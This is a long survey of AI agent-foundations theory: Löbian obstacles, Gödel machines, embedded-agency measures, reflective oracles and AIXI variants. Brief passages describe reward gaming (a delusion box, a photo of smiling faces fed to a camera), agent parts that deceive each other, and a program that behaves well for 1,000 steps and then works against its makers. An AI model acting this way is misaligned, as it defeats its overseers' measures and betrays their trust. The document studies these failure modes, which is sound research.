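In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest remedy, each version of the agent uses a weaker theory than the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is left with T₀ and can't justify another in the same way. These theories are all consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one assumption about very large infinite sets is added.

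Starting higher in the hierarchy of theories only delays the point at which the agent runs out of them. In this model, an agent that keeps the same code is also choosing a successor, so it may use up a theory whenever it relies on its own later judgement. If it did this once a second, it would use up a million theories in less than 12 days.

Fallenstein's 2013 result is more promising. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each Tₙ proves that the next one, Tₙ₊₁, can be trusted about a restricted class of statements. Since the sequence never ends, the agent can justify any number of rewrites. Each statement in the class must have the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any particular number. "At every time step, the AI has not destroyed the world" qualifies in a computable environment. "Somebody will eventually press the button" doesn't qualify,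 because no finite check could refute it, so this kind of trust doesn't support the argument for waiting.

A comparison of expected utilities doesn't obviously have the required form, because it involves infinite sums over future steps. Fallenstein and Soares rewrote the comparison using the fact that the weights on future steps have a finite total. For any number of steps, they add the utility the suggested action has yielded so far to the maximum it could still yield. This sum must never be smaller than the utility the fallback action yields over any finite number of steps.

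Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the fallback action earns 0.5 per step before weighting. An action that earns 0.4 per step has a weighted total of 0.35 after three steps, and later steps can add at most 0.125, so its total can't exceed 0.475. The fallback action has a weighted total of 0.484 after five steps, so a finite calculation can show that the other action is worse. No such calculation would rule out an action that earns 0.8 per step.

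This solution works with Orseau and Ring's weights, but not with the prior they prefer. The expected utilities must be rational numbers that a computer can calculate exactly, whereas a universal prior over all computable worlds can only be approximated. Fallenstein and Soares left out most of the details for lack of space and considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

Another option is to restrict what the successor can do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting it prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this might mean protecting parts of the source code from rewriting. The first agent then keeps control of the actions but gives up much of the benefit of a more capable successor.

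*Working through a small tiling result* relaxes what the agent has to prove. "Tiling" means that an agent passes its properties on to each successor, like a repeated tile. In the paper's example, somebody asks a program either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Every program in the chain should accept the chocolate. If a program accepts only successors that it can prove will follow this rule, it rejects an exact copy of itself, because it can't prove that it follows the rule itself.

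The proposed fix counts a program as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. The program can now accept its own copy, because it needs to know only that a proof will exist for each later successor, not that those proofs are correct. An outside observer still needs to know that the proofs are correct to conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate. The post calls the method brittle and notes that it still rejects, for example, a program that looks for a proof that a proof of its successor's goodness exists.

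### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, it is close to a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to remain the same kind of agent, with the same fallback policy, at the next step. They argue that such a machine faces two problems.

A Gödel machine can only become another Gödel machine that uses the same theory if it proves that the theory is consistent, which it can't do. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

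The machine also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than keeping its current code, because the proof requires an upper bound on how well the current code would do. If the machine's theory were inconsistent, its verifier might approve anything, including the best possible policy if the suggester happened to propose it. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback.

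These arguments apply to a model that resembles a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares describe Schmidhuber's design as somewhat more realistic than theirs, and they don't prove a theorem about its full specification.

In a related result from the theory of computation, Moser and colleagues show that a Gödel machine with a sound proof system never accepts a false improvement but misses infinitely many real ones. A computer could list every rewrite the machine would accept by working through all possible proofs. In their setting, however, no computer can list all real improvements, because that would require recognising every program that never gives the right answer. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted rewrites would give a complete list of real improvements, which is impossible.

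This limit is weaker than the Löbian obstacle in one respect, because a machine could miss infinitely many obscure improvements and still be very useful. The Löbian obstacle affects the ordinary case in which a system tries to replace itself with a slightly better version of the same design.

### Whether Orseau and Ring avoided self-reference

Fallenstein and Soares's results are compatible with Orseau and Ring's claim that their measure avoids self-reference. The measure gives a definite score to an agent that procrastinates forever and to one that refuses every rewrite. Neither score depends on what the agent can prove about itself, so the measure ranks both agents correctly.

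The highest-scoring program might not use proofs at all. It could replace itself with a successor using a rule of thumb that happens to work in its environment. The Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can justify, but an agent can make a good choice without being able to justify it.

The problem of self-reference returns when someone has to choose a program and justify the choice, and even human designers face a version of it. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that if trusting another agent means formally proving that its conclusions will be true, a purely logical agent can trust only systems that reason with a strictly weaker theory. This would be a serious difficulty for people who want to build something that reasons better than they do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore moved the problem from the measure to the programmer or AI system that has to act on it.

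### From proof to probability

Fallenstein and Soares continued this work in a report on what they called Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented Vingean reflection as a way for an agent to reason reliably about its future versions. The name refers to Vernor Vinge's observation that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. Much of the later work no longer requires proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that maximise expected utility and ask when one would have no reason to modify itself. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, so it chooses the response it would have wanted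 to commit to before it knew what it would observe.

An agent that will choose between two buttons tomorrow illustrates the main theorem. Today it could rewire itself so that it has to press the green one.

1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as acting normally today and pressing green tomorrow by choice.
2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of an action today and a button tomorrow.
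3. If the agent expects to choose its part of the best combination tomorrow anyway, it gains nothing by rewiring itself.

Before it chooses, the agent must know the rule by which it will decide, though it doesn't need to know which button it will press. It must also expect its choice to be worth as much as the best one. Demski and colleagues list the need for this expectation as a weakness, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* instead allows an error that shrinks on average as the agent learns.

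Equating rewiring with choosing freely excludes many of the environments that interested Orseau and Ring. Demski and colleagues call this a fairness assumption, and say that an environment would be unfair if it punished an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python. The Simpleton Gambit is unfair in this sense because it rewards the agent for the code it installs. The guarantee, like Everitt and colleagues' theorem on self-modification, no longer holds once the environment responds to the agent's code.

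The theorem also needs probabilities that can refer to themselves, since the agent has expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest handling these with the framework by Christiano and colleagues, which Fallenstein and Soares reported as vulnerable to procrastination. Replacing proofs with probabilities therefore removes Löb's theorem from the argument, but any complete version would still have to address the procrastination problem.

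Other researchers have loosened different parts of the problem:

- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) keeps formal logic but weakens it. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It offers two weaker logics that avoid this.
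- *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimates based on heuristic arguments, which new evidence can overturn. It finds it plausible that a system of this kind could trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply.
- *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a system can't fully certify its successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

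The last approach is closest to how developers test real systems, but a limited test can miss the gradual loss of ability that Moser and colleagues described.

In *seeking collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilities could be strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious. He knew of nobody else from the earlier research on tiling who was still working on it. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the AI safety training programme MATS, his current project uses logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress, and the aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

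## The measure compared with MIRI's list of open problems

MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's work on successors, called space-time embedded intelligence a better fit for the real world than the traditional agent framework. But MIRI didn't adopt Orseau and Ring's measure as its standard of success. Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) as a series of open "technical problems", many of them about how an agent could reason from inside its world.

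Soares and Fallenstein explained what they wanted with an analogy to chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but the idea became a basic tool of computer chess. They point out that a programmer needs this idea as well as a definition of checkmate.

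MIRI wanted a "scoring metric" that would measure how well an agent inside its world achieves its goals. Orseau and Ring had published a measure of this kind in 2012, but MIRI still considered the problem open.

### Learning about a world from inside it

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explains MIRI's reasons, starting with Solomonoff's prediction problem. In that problem, an agent receives one bit at a time from a separate environment and estimates the probability that the next bit will be 1. Solomonoff specified which environments are possible, how much weight each one gets, and how to score the predictions. Naturalized induction is the corresponding problem for an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it, and Soares argues that all three questions are open again in this case.

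Most computable worlds don't contain the agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on them. But there was no good definition of what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm. The set of possible worlds must also include the real one, and current physics may be wrong about what the real world is, as Newtonian physics was.

An agent is harder to score when it can change what it has to predict. Soares asks whether the agent should score higher for building new sensors, or for making its environment more predictable. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent shows the danger of scoring an agent only on accuracy, since it used the delusion box to feed itself the same observation forever.

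| What a definition must specify | Solomonoff's prediction problem | Orseau and Ring's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The possible worlds | Every computable environment | Whatever ρ includes, with no test of whether a world embeds the agent |
| The score | Accuracy in predicting the next bit | Expected utility, so a new sensor counts only if it leads to more utility |
| The weights | Simpler environments get more | ρ again, which the designers supply |

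In a footnote, Soares writes that Orseau and Ring describe the problem people face when they build an embedded agent. He objects that their description requires a ρ that already contains our beliefs about the environment, so it "sheds little light" on naturalized induction.

The footnote is right about learning. Without the human knowledge that Orseau and Ring recommend building into ρ, the evaluator couldn't predict what the computer would do with the bits of the starting program. A program that is brilliant on one processor is meaningless on another, and in some worlds the bits would never run. The evaluator would have little basis for ranking the brilliant program above a random string, so most of the useful information has to come from the human knowledge.

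Soares's criticism is less fair on scoring, where the measure gives a definite answer. The definition he holds up as a model, Legg and Hutter's measure, also depends on its prior. The length of the shortest program for an environment varies with the choice of universal machine, which is roughly the choice of programming language. In Solomonoff's problem, this choice changes the error bounds only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". An embedded measure with a simplicity prior could have the same problem.

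The recent paper *The World Is Bigger!* suggests what "embed" could mean. Lewandowski and colleagues consider an environment that can carry out any computation, and say that it simulates an algorithm by performing each step through its own changes of state. This makes the word more precise but hardly narrows the set of possible worlds, because any such environment can simulate any algorithm. They also use the environment as the universal machine for measuring complexity, so they don't have to choose a machine separately, but this doesn't help an agent that doesn't yet know which environment it is in.

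### The Heating Up game

Soares illustrates the limits of dualist measures with a game. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute but takes a great deal of computation to undo. The box has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Since computation produces heat, an agent that tries to crack the box may lose everything.

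Legg's measure can't express the Heating Up game because it gives the same score to two programs that always act alike, even if one needs a million times as much computation. In the game, those programs could get different rewards. Adding heat to the list of actions wouldn't help, because an agent outside the environment could compute without limit and still choose "no heat". Bounded optimality accounts for computing time, but its machine is also outside the environment, so the thermometer can't detect its heat.

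The space-time embedded measure can express the game because the environment runs the agent, and running it produces heat. Suppose each unit of computation warms the computer by 1 degree, and the computer loses up to 10 degrees per step. The box destroys the prizes if the computer gets more than 100 degrees above its starting temperature. Reversing the hash takes 10,000 units of computation, and the computer can do at most 50 per step. The table counts a prize taken at the first step as 1 point.

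| Starting program | Result | Score if each step of delay costs 0.1% | Score if each step of delay costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize immediately | One prize at step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computes at full speed | Overheats at step 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Computes 10 units per step | Ten prizes at step 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.0004 |
| Already contains the answer | Ten prizes at step 1 | 10 | 10 |

Soares asks whether a clever agent could crack the box without ever getting too hot, and says that this depends on the environment and the agent's hardware. Here the agent can do it by working slowly. The slow program is worth more than the single prize if the horizon weights fall by less than about 0.23% per step.

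The last row shows that the best program depends heavily on ρ. If ρ describes one particular box, some program contains the right answer from the start, and the measure selects it even if nobody knows which program it is. Soares says about Solomonoff's problem that if an agent only has to predict one specific environment, the best agents will have that environment built in, so the test hardly measures learning. If ρ instead covers boxes with 2^256 equally likely answers, a built-in answer will almost never work, and the best of these programs is either the slow one or the one that takes a single prize.

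None of this helps an agent in front of the box. The agent has to compute to find out how hot a plan would make it, and computing also heats it. Simulating every step of the hash reversal would take at least as much computation as doing it. The agent therefore needs a way to estimate, with little computation, the result of a calculation it hasn't done.

MIRI calls this kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person can know every part of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of each hypothesis.

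A limit on computation doesn't solve the problem either. Soares imagines an agent that considers every world that needs at most *t* computing steps per turn. Running all these worlds takes the agent more than *t* steps, so any world that contains the agent needs more than *t* steps. The agent therefore gives zero probability to every world that could contain it.

### The four areas of "Embedded Agency"

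*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) organises MIRI's open problems around two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen, controls only through the buttons, and can hold entirely in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. AIXI is like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy as well as they understand Alexei.

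They divide the subject into four overlapping areas. The table shows how much of each area Orseau and Ring cover in their four papers.

| Area | What Orseau and Ring define | What they assume away | What they never raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory: how to choose | A score for every starting program, even in worlds that read its code | The agent's own comparison of its options | Proofs about one's own choices, and dilemmas involving copies |
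| World-models: how to form beliefs | A world that stores and runs the agent, and the probability of finding a given memory | Where ρ comes from | Logical uncertainty, and goals that no longer fit a better theory of the world |
| Delegation: how to build or become a trustworthy successor | The value of a successor by present goals, and the effects of faked inputs and damaged code | How to write the utility function, and in 2011 how to predict a successor | How a successor could learn its maker's goals or accept correction |
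| Conflict between parts: how to remain one agent | The combined result of everything the program does | Any need to look inside the program | Parts that develop goals of their own |

### Choosing between $5 and $10

In Demski and Garrabrant's basic decision puzzle, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about how much each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. Given enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

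1. Consider the sentence "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."
2. If this sentence has a proof, the agent will find the proof and take the $5.
3. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half is also true, because logic treats an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.
4. The agent's theory can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is provable.

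Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help. For example, an agent might know that it will go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It would then expect going right to turn out badly, because it would be malfunctioning, and might always go left for that reason alone.

Orseau and Ring's measure doesn't have this difficulty. A program that takes the $10 scores higher than one that takes the $5, and the evaluator never has to consider what a program would get by acting differently than it does. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this outside view of a problem, and say that before different agents can be tried in the same situation, somebody must already have divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is "most of the work".

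The division is harder when the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two robots run identical code, and each must cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other robot gets 0. If the evaluator assumes that both robots will have the same code, cooperative code scores 3 and defecting code scores 1. If the evaluator changes only one robot's code, defecting code scores 1 point more than cooperative code whatever the other robot does.

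Causal decision theorists defend the second answer, but Soares and Fallenstein reject it because identical programs must act identically. They would therefore want the evaluator to account for the link between the two robots' code. In the earlier example of cautious and bold code, however, the evaluator had to ignore a correlation between the code and the world to get the right answer. Orseau and Ring don't explain how to tell these cases apart. Their equation is exact only after somebody has decided what else would change if the starting program were different.

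### Beliefs in a world too large to model

Bayesian learning usually assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Emmy can't rely on this, because a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of herself. Without realizability, an agent's predictions can still be nearly as good as those of its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may never converge.

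For example, suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or that it does so 40% of the time. The agent starts by giving them equal weight, but the coin is actually fair. The agent is 98% sure of the first hypothesis when heads are ahead by ten, and 98% sure of the second when tails are ahead by ten. With a fair coin the lead keeps changing sides, so the agent will forever switch between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

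A space-time embedded agent doesn't need any particular kind of belief to get a score, but the evaluator needs an adequate ρ. Demski and Garrabrant object to this requirement because it makes Orseau and Ring's approach rely on "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside". MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the earlier web version of this part of the survey, contains the same objection.

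MIRI's researchers want to explain how an agent can think about a world larger than itself, and an outside designer doesn't face that difficulty. Their objection is not that the calculation is impractical. They compare themselves to a theorist who is happy to study a model that nobody could run, as long as it explains something about systems that people can run.

This is a good objection to treating the measure as a theory of reasoning, but a weaker one to treating it as a definition of success. Chess players need a definition of checkmate even though it doesn't explain how to find good moves.

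Orseau and Ring come closest to Emmy's position in their paper on memory, where an agent must infer its world and the time from its present memory alone. Demski and Garrabrant list similar problems under anthropic reasoning. They also suggest that an agent may need a "bridging hypothesis" to connect its inner experience with a physical description of the world. The memory paper doesn't need one because it assumes that the environment's latest output is the agent's memory.

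### Goals that survive delegation

Orseau and Ring cover more of the delegation problem. Their 2011 agent judges a possible successor by its own current utility function, and Everitt and colleagues later worked out when this makes self-modification harmless. In this area, Demski and Garrabrant also include the Löbian obstacle and the problem of stating a goal correctly.

MIRI's list covers this problem under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody tries to maximise it. This can happen in several ways. The measure may be an imperfect guide to the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players only by height will be disappointed on average. It may be correlated with the goal without causing it, just as carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain but doesn't make it rain. It may also work well for ordinary options and fail for extreme ones,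 or another agent may deliberately manipulate it.

The delusion box lets an agent manipulate such a stand-in, and Soares gives a similar example. An agent rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces may put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Soares concludes that a measure has to evaluate what happens in the world as well as what the agent observes.

The utility function in the final version of Orseau and Ring's measure can count the live cells in the whole Game of Life, in which case fooling the agent's sensors won't raise the score.

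Live cells are easy to count because the game consists of cells. Soares asks how to reward an agent for making diamond, which he defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the model of the world is a computer program, somebody has to work out which of its internal states represent atoms. This is harder if the program uses quantum physics, in which nothing corresponds exactly to an atom in the older sense. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. Orseau and Ring leave the problem to whoever writes the utility function.

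A utility function that refers to people raises a further problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. An agent that aims to satisfy human preferences might give everyone the drug, because their preferences would then be easier to satisfy.

### Conflict inside the agent

Demski and Garrabrant's fourth area concerns agents whose parts work against each other. In one example, one part of an agent tries to form accurate beliefs, while another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to deceive the first than to improve anything in the world.

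Such conflicts can also arise by accident. A search through many possible programs may find one that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the goal that guided the search. For instance, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

Testing can't fully exclude such programs. Suppose we want a program that prints only 1s, and we can watch its output but can't understand its code. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. To be certain about a program of *L* bits, we would have to watch it for as long as any *L*-bit program can take to print its first 0. That time grows faster than any computable function of *L*.

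Orseau and Ring's evaluator can score a program without testing it, because ρ gives the probability of everything the program might do. A program scores lower if its parts waste effort working against each other. But a conflict that starts late may barely lower the score. If each step has 1% less weight than the one before, everything after the first 1,000 steps makes up only about 0.004% of the total weight. A program could act perfectly for 1,000 steps, then work against its makers, and still get almost the maximum score. Flatter weights would only delay this point, because their total must still be finite.

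### How informal is MIRI's work?

Demski and Garrabrant call *Embedded Agency* an informal survey. The equations in Soares's report all describe Solomonoff's and Hutter's dualist problems. He gives none for naturalized induction because he doesn't think anyone knows how to write one.

MIRI's research as a whole is much more formal. Besides the results on successors and the reflective oracles discussed in the next section, Soares and Fallenstein cite 2014 work by Bárász and colleagues on programs that read each other's code. Some of these programs can use what they prove about each other to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without letting a defector exploit them. The agenda also cites a negative result from 2013. Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable way to assign prior probabilities to logical sentences, and Sawin and Demski showed that no computer can approximate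 it.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which Demski and Garrabrant describe, has a numerical guarantee against some forms of Goodhart's law. Suppose people trust a random way of choosing actions because it leads them to overrate an action by at most 0.1 points on average. A quantilizer ranks the actions by their estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. The expected overestimate is then at most 0.1/*f*, which is 1 point for the top 10% and 10 points for the top 1%.

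By contrast, Orseau and Ring's final paper contains no numbered theorems, so the two approaches can't be classed simply as formal and informal. MIRI's researchers proved more, but each result has its own standard of success, and a design that meets one standard may fail another. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers, so its protection against Goodhart's law might not last. Orseau and Ring's measure would include both the protection and its later loss in one score, if somebody could supply ρ and a utility function that expressed what people want.

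## Universal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its observations but not its own actions. Its prior treats each action as an input from outside, so none of the worlds AIXI considers explains why it acts as it does. Orseau and Ring's measure puts the agent's whole computation into the environment, but someone outside then has to choose the agent's program. In a later approach that lies between these two, the agent still makes its own choices but predicts its actions and observations together, as one sequence produced by one universe.

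### One sequence from one universe

A universe, in this sense, is a rule that generates the whole history, including the agent's part of it.

| Model | What the prior predicts | What gets maximised |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The next observation, given the action | Every present and future action, by the agent |
| Joint prediction | The next action, and then the next observation | The present action and sometimes later ones, by the agent |
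| Space-time embedded measure | The next contents of the agent's memory | The starting program, once, by an outside evaluator |

AIXI changes the weights of its hypotheses only when an observation arrives. With joint prediction, the agent's own action changes them too:

w(q | ha) = w(q | h) · q(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here *q* is a possible universe, *w* is its weight, and q(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in that universe. Universes that gave the action a higher probability gain weight, so the agent can learn about the world from its own actions.

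This changes its choice in the earlier game between two robots, where each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. Suppose an agent gives 80% of its weight to universes in which the other robot runs the same code. In the rest, the other robot cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. If the agent cooperates, there is a 90% chance that the other robot does too, so the expected score is 2.7. If the agent defects, that chance is 10%, and the expected score is 1.3. AIXI would give the other robot the same chance of cooperating in both cases, so it would always value defecting 1 point higher than cooperating. The joint predictor cooperates here if universes with identical code have more than a third of the weight.

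Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. But an agent that treats its own actions as evidence can prefer an option that is worse in every world, as in the earlier example of cautious and bold code.

### Why the simplest version can fail to learn

The most direct way to build an agent that predicts its own actions is to apply Solomonoff induction to the entire sequence of actions and observations. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter studied the resulting agent, joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When he announced the paper, Wyeth wrote that he had found no solid formal proof of the common claim that AIXI couldn't work as an embedded agent.

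Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any universe it considers. The process that generates the true history is therefore not among its hypotheses, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed the worst case, treating the actions as if an adversary had picked them.

Their test environment returns the agent's action as its reward, so action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. If the rule takes 10 bits to encode, AIXI's prior gives the series of correct rewards a probability of at least about 2^(−10), however long the series gets, so its prediction errors must shrink to zero. For the joint predictor, Wyeth and Hutter proved that some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero. The predictor then remains clearly less than certain, at infinitely many steps, of a reward that any human observer would predict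 correctly.

The joint predictor is vulnerable because it also weights universes by how well they predict the actions. A universe with the right rule for rewards may have to treat each action as a coin toss, so universes that predict the actions better can gain more weight, even if they predict the rewards worse. The proof relies on a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, whose construction uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the bits that cause the problem.

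Rescaling the probabilities by Solomonoff normalisation repairs this failure. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Since rescaling alone brings the correct reward's probability to 1 in the limit, the original predictor must have given the wrong reward almost no probability. The missing probability must instead lie in the gap, the chance that the sequence stops. If the gap means death, as Martin and colleagues proposed, then the joint predictor, unlike AIXI, keeps assigning substantial probability to immediate death however long it survives.

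Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation works in environments with chance events, but this is an open problem. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would choose the harmful actions, since its own policy may be nothing like an adversary's. They have therefore proved that its predictions can fail, but not that the agent behaves badly. Their theorems don't cover the other commonly asserted failures, such as ignoring damage and the resources that computation uses.

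They also describe a compromise in which each universe still predicts both actions and observations, but only observations change the weights. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every series of observations at least as much probability as either AIXI's prior or the joint predictor does. However, they praise reflective AIXI most among the existing approaches to embedding AIXI, calling it excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

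### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Reflective AIXI came from MIRI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) starts from the problem that AIXI can't consider worlds containing another agent as powerful as itself. A halting oracle, which reveals whether a program will ever finish, doesn't solve this because it can answer questions only about programs that have no halting oracle. A predictor that uses the oracle is therefore still too powerful to appear in its own hypotheses.

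A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Unlike the oracle in Orseau and Ring's papers, it doesn't run the agent. Each query is whether a program *M*, given an input *x*, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above *p*, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − *p*. Otherwise it may answer at random.

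The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is wrong.

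The oracle also has some freedom when a program might never finish. Suppose a program outputs 0 with probability 0.6, outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. When asked whether the probability of a 1 is greater than *p*, the oracle must answer yes for every *p* below 0.3 and no for every *p* above 0.4, but it can switch anywhere in between. If it switches at 0.35, the completed probabilities are 0.65 for 0 and 0.35 for 1, which add up to 1. A reflective agent's probabilities therefore always include a next observation.

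The reflective version of Solomonoff induction is a program with access to the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues state that its predictions converge to the true probabilities in any environment that such a program can compute. One such environment always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, and there the predictor gives both bits a probability of 1/2. Similarly, reflective AIXI's hypotheses can include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes the other agents as a "non-distinguished part" of the environment, since they are programs like everything else in it.

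### Agents that can model their equals

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used these oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. Players who learn by Bayesian updating come to predict each other if each gives some initial probability to the other's actual strategy. This probability, called the grain of truth, is hard to arrange because the best reply to a set of strategies usually lies outside the set.

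In their example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain step or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is another strategy of this kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set. Leike and colleagues proved that the set of all strategies computable with a reflective oracle doesn't have this problem. It contains every computable strategy and the best replies of Bayesian agents that consider the whole set.

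They also proved that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle. At stage *k*, the procedure takes the first *k* questions, allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k), and runs each program for *k* steps to check that the answers are consistent. It refines the answers at the next stage and backtracks if it reaches a dead end. The answers are called limit computable because they eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have.

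Reflective AIXI is easier to compute than the original AIXI, even though it can reason about more worlds. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the original isn't limit computable, but that a version accepting slightly less than the best value is. Reflective AIXI can choose at random between two equally good actions, so it never has to establish that they are exactly equal.

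Agents with a grain of truth can still behave badly if they also have to learn what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents each show one side of a penny. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads and so wins only a third of the rounds. The second could win every round by doing the opposite of the first, but its prior makes the agent almost certain that any change will bring a reward of 0 forever. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. They pick one possible world at random according to their beliefs, act as if it were real for a while, and then pick again. Leike and colleagues proved that these agents approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own strategy.

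In both papers, the agent's actions are still inputs to its predictions. Other agents can model it, but it doesn't model itself as part of their world. Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023, also predicts its own policy, separately from its environment. The argument that it behaves like AIXI in the long run requires its actual policy to be among the policies it considers, and nobody had shown this was possible. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to provide a suitable set of policies.

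### Learning a rule when the actions follow no rule

Reflective oracles also remove the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studied sequences in which a computable rule governs some of the bits and the others can be arbitrary. The joint predictor faces such a sequence if the arbitrary bits are the actions and the rest are the observations.

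The proof compares the reflective predictor with a second predictor that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the reflective predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The second predictor is computable with the oracle, so it is one of the reflective predictor's hypotheses, and the reflective predictor can't do much worse than it over the whole sequence. The two differ only on the bits that the rule covers, so the reflective predictor's total error on those bits is bounded. The argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction because its hypotheses can't compute its forecasts.

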